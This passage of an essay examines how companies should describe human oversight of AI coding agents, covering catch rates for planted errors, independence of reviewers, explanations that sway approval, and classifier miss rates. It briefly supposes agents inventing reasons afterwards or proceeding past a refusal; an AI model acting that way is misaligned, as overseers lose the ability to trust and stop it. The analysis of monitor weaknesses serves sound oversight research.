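Tracking requires someone to decide whose reasons are relevant, because the developer, the company and the customers may have different ones. Neither condition specifies how reliably a system must respond, so a company can't use the conditions instead of a catch rate.

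### What an honest claim would state

The company could replace its one sentence about human approval with five pieces of information. The third column of this table imagines a better arrangement for the same migration:

| What to state | Rubber-stamping developer | A better arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks | The developer who asked for the migration | A colleague who knows the foreign addresses |
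| With what information | The command and the agent's account of it | Fifty converted addresses that the colleague chose, beside the originals |
| At what point | Before every command | Before the deletion, once a test has shown that the backup works |
| With what measured catch rate | Unknown | 18 of 20 planted errors, including 6 of the 8 that automated tests missed |
| With what power to stop the system | Can press "no", but falls behind schedule | The deletion can't run without the colleague's consent, and the colleague can postpone the launch |

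The independence of a check depends mostly on where the checker's information comes from. If the agent chose the fifty addresses, the colleague would be checking the agent's picture of the database rather than the database itself. An explanation from the agent doesn't solve this problem. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) cites an experiment in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Lumbroso distinguishes explanations that help the reader understand from those that only get the reader to approve. The same sentence can do either. An agent might report that it resolved a conflict between two versions of a file by keeping the newer one, but the reader can't judge from this whether that was the right choice.

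Lumbroso therefore proposes that every important decision should come with a statement of what would have reversed it, in a form that someone else can test. The agent could add that it kept the newer version because the older one referred to a part of the program that no longer exists, which a reader can check. The colleague could record that they approved the deletion because all fifty addresses matched, and would have refused if even one had lost a line. A later investigator could repeat that check, but could not do so from a record that contains only "Approved, 14:32". Lumbroso's examples are mostly self-reported episodes from a single person's work, so they show that the practice is possible but not how much it improves oversight. Agents and people can also invent reasons afterwards, although testing may expose an invented reason if it is stated in a form that others can check.

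Companies are most likely to leave out the catch rate. It should include how often the checker catches errors that the other safeguards miss, since catching those is what the checker adds. In the planted-command experiment, testers caught 13.6% of the commands overall, but only about 5% of those the classifier had missed. The imaginary colleague caught 6 out of 8 errors, which is much better, though with so few errors the true rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 93%. The company should also report how often the checker rejects good work, what kinds of error it planted, and how long the checker had been working, because a rate measured in the first ten minutes of the morning is a poor guide to the rate at the hundredth prompt of the day.

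The colleague needs real power to stop the system, both in the software and in the workplace. If they refuse, the scaffold must block the deletion before it begins, even if the agent tries to proceed. They must also be able to refuse without risking their job. A reviewer whom managers criticise for every delay has less power in practice than the permission settings grant.

The overnight developer's company could make an honest claim too: "No person reviewed individual commands. Most were checked by a classifier that missed 11% of dangerous commands in the supplier's test. The next morning, a developer compared 200 addresses with the backup before we deleted the backup." This sounds less reassuring than "a human approved every command", but it gives customers more reason to think their addresses survived.

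Customers would still have to trust the company's figures, and a company that tests its own overseers can plant errors that are easy to catch. It would help if an outsider chose the errors, kept them secret until the test was over, and published the result. Apollo Research did something like the first two for Anthropic's classifier when it retested the classifier on attacks that Anthropic had never seen.
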